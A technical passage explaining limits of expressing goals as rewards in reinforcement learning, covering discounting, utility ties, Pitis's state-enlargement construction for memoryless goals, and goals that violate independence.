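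Varying discounts only approximate the goal of having a robot keep returning to its charging station. Suppose each return has a reward of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, with no discounting in between. A thousand returns followed by none are then worth 0.99996, which is more than the 0.99 for a 99% chance of endless returns and a 1% chance of none. For any discount below 1, enough returns are worth nearly as much as infinitely many.

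Even when a single delivery is enough, ties between plans can make a planner put it off forever, like the agent that keeps looping before it leaves. In an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, any positive return has a utility of 1 and a return of 0 has a utility of 0, so delivering after any finite delay is as good as delivering now. For discounted problems with no step limit, their guarantees exclude such cases by requiring that a small change in the return never cause a large jump in utility.

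### Whether a larger state always works

If a goal concerns finite histories and satisfies the expected utility axioms, the state can always be enlarged to make the goal memoryless. Pitis described a way to do this in 2019. Two histories belong to the same group if they end in the same state and the owner ranks all future policies the same way after either one. Each group becomes a state of a new process. In the promise example, the groups correspond to the two values of the bit. Applying the argument for the affine recursion to each group gives the rewards and discounts.

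Pitis warns that there may be uncountably many groups even if the original process has finitely many states. This can happen only with infinitely many actions, such as a continuous range of steering angles, because finitely many states and actions produce only countably many finite histories. But even a finite number of groups can be unmanageable. Suppose the owner wants the robot's second 20 steps to repeat its first 20 exactly. With 10 possible transitions at each step, there are 10^20 different first halves. Each requires a different second half, so no two can share a group.

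The memorylessness axiom therefore rules out goals only when the state description is fixed. If the designer can choose any description, the axiom rules out no ranking of finite histories that satisfies the expected utility axioms, because the state can always include the whole history. The axiom then determines how much the agent has to remember.

That is still an important restriction in practice. If only the owner knows about the promise to Ann, she can calculate the correct reward for each visit, but the robot can't tell which customer to visit. Some agents learn their own summary of the past with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Pitis cites one as an example of his construction, but training doesn't guarantee that the summary keeps the information the goal requires.

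A larger state also can't repair a violation of independence, such as that of the owner who ranks every lottery with a risk of disaster below every lottery without that risk. Ávila Pires and colleagues consider a similar goal, under which a policy is acceptable only if its return is certain not to be negative. They prove that no reward can express this goal, even when the state includes the stock. When the number of steps is limited and there is no discounting, an agent can still find the best policy by planning backwards, but it must track the whole distribution of returns instead of a single expected value.
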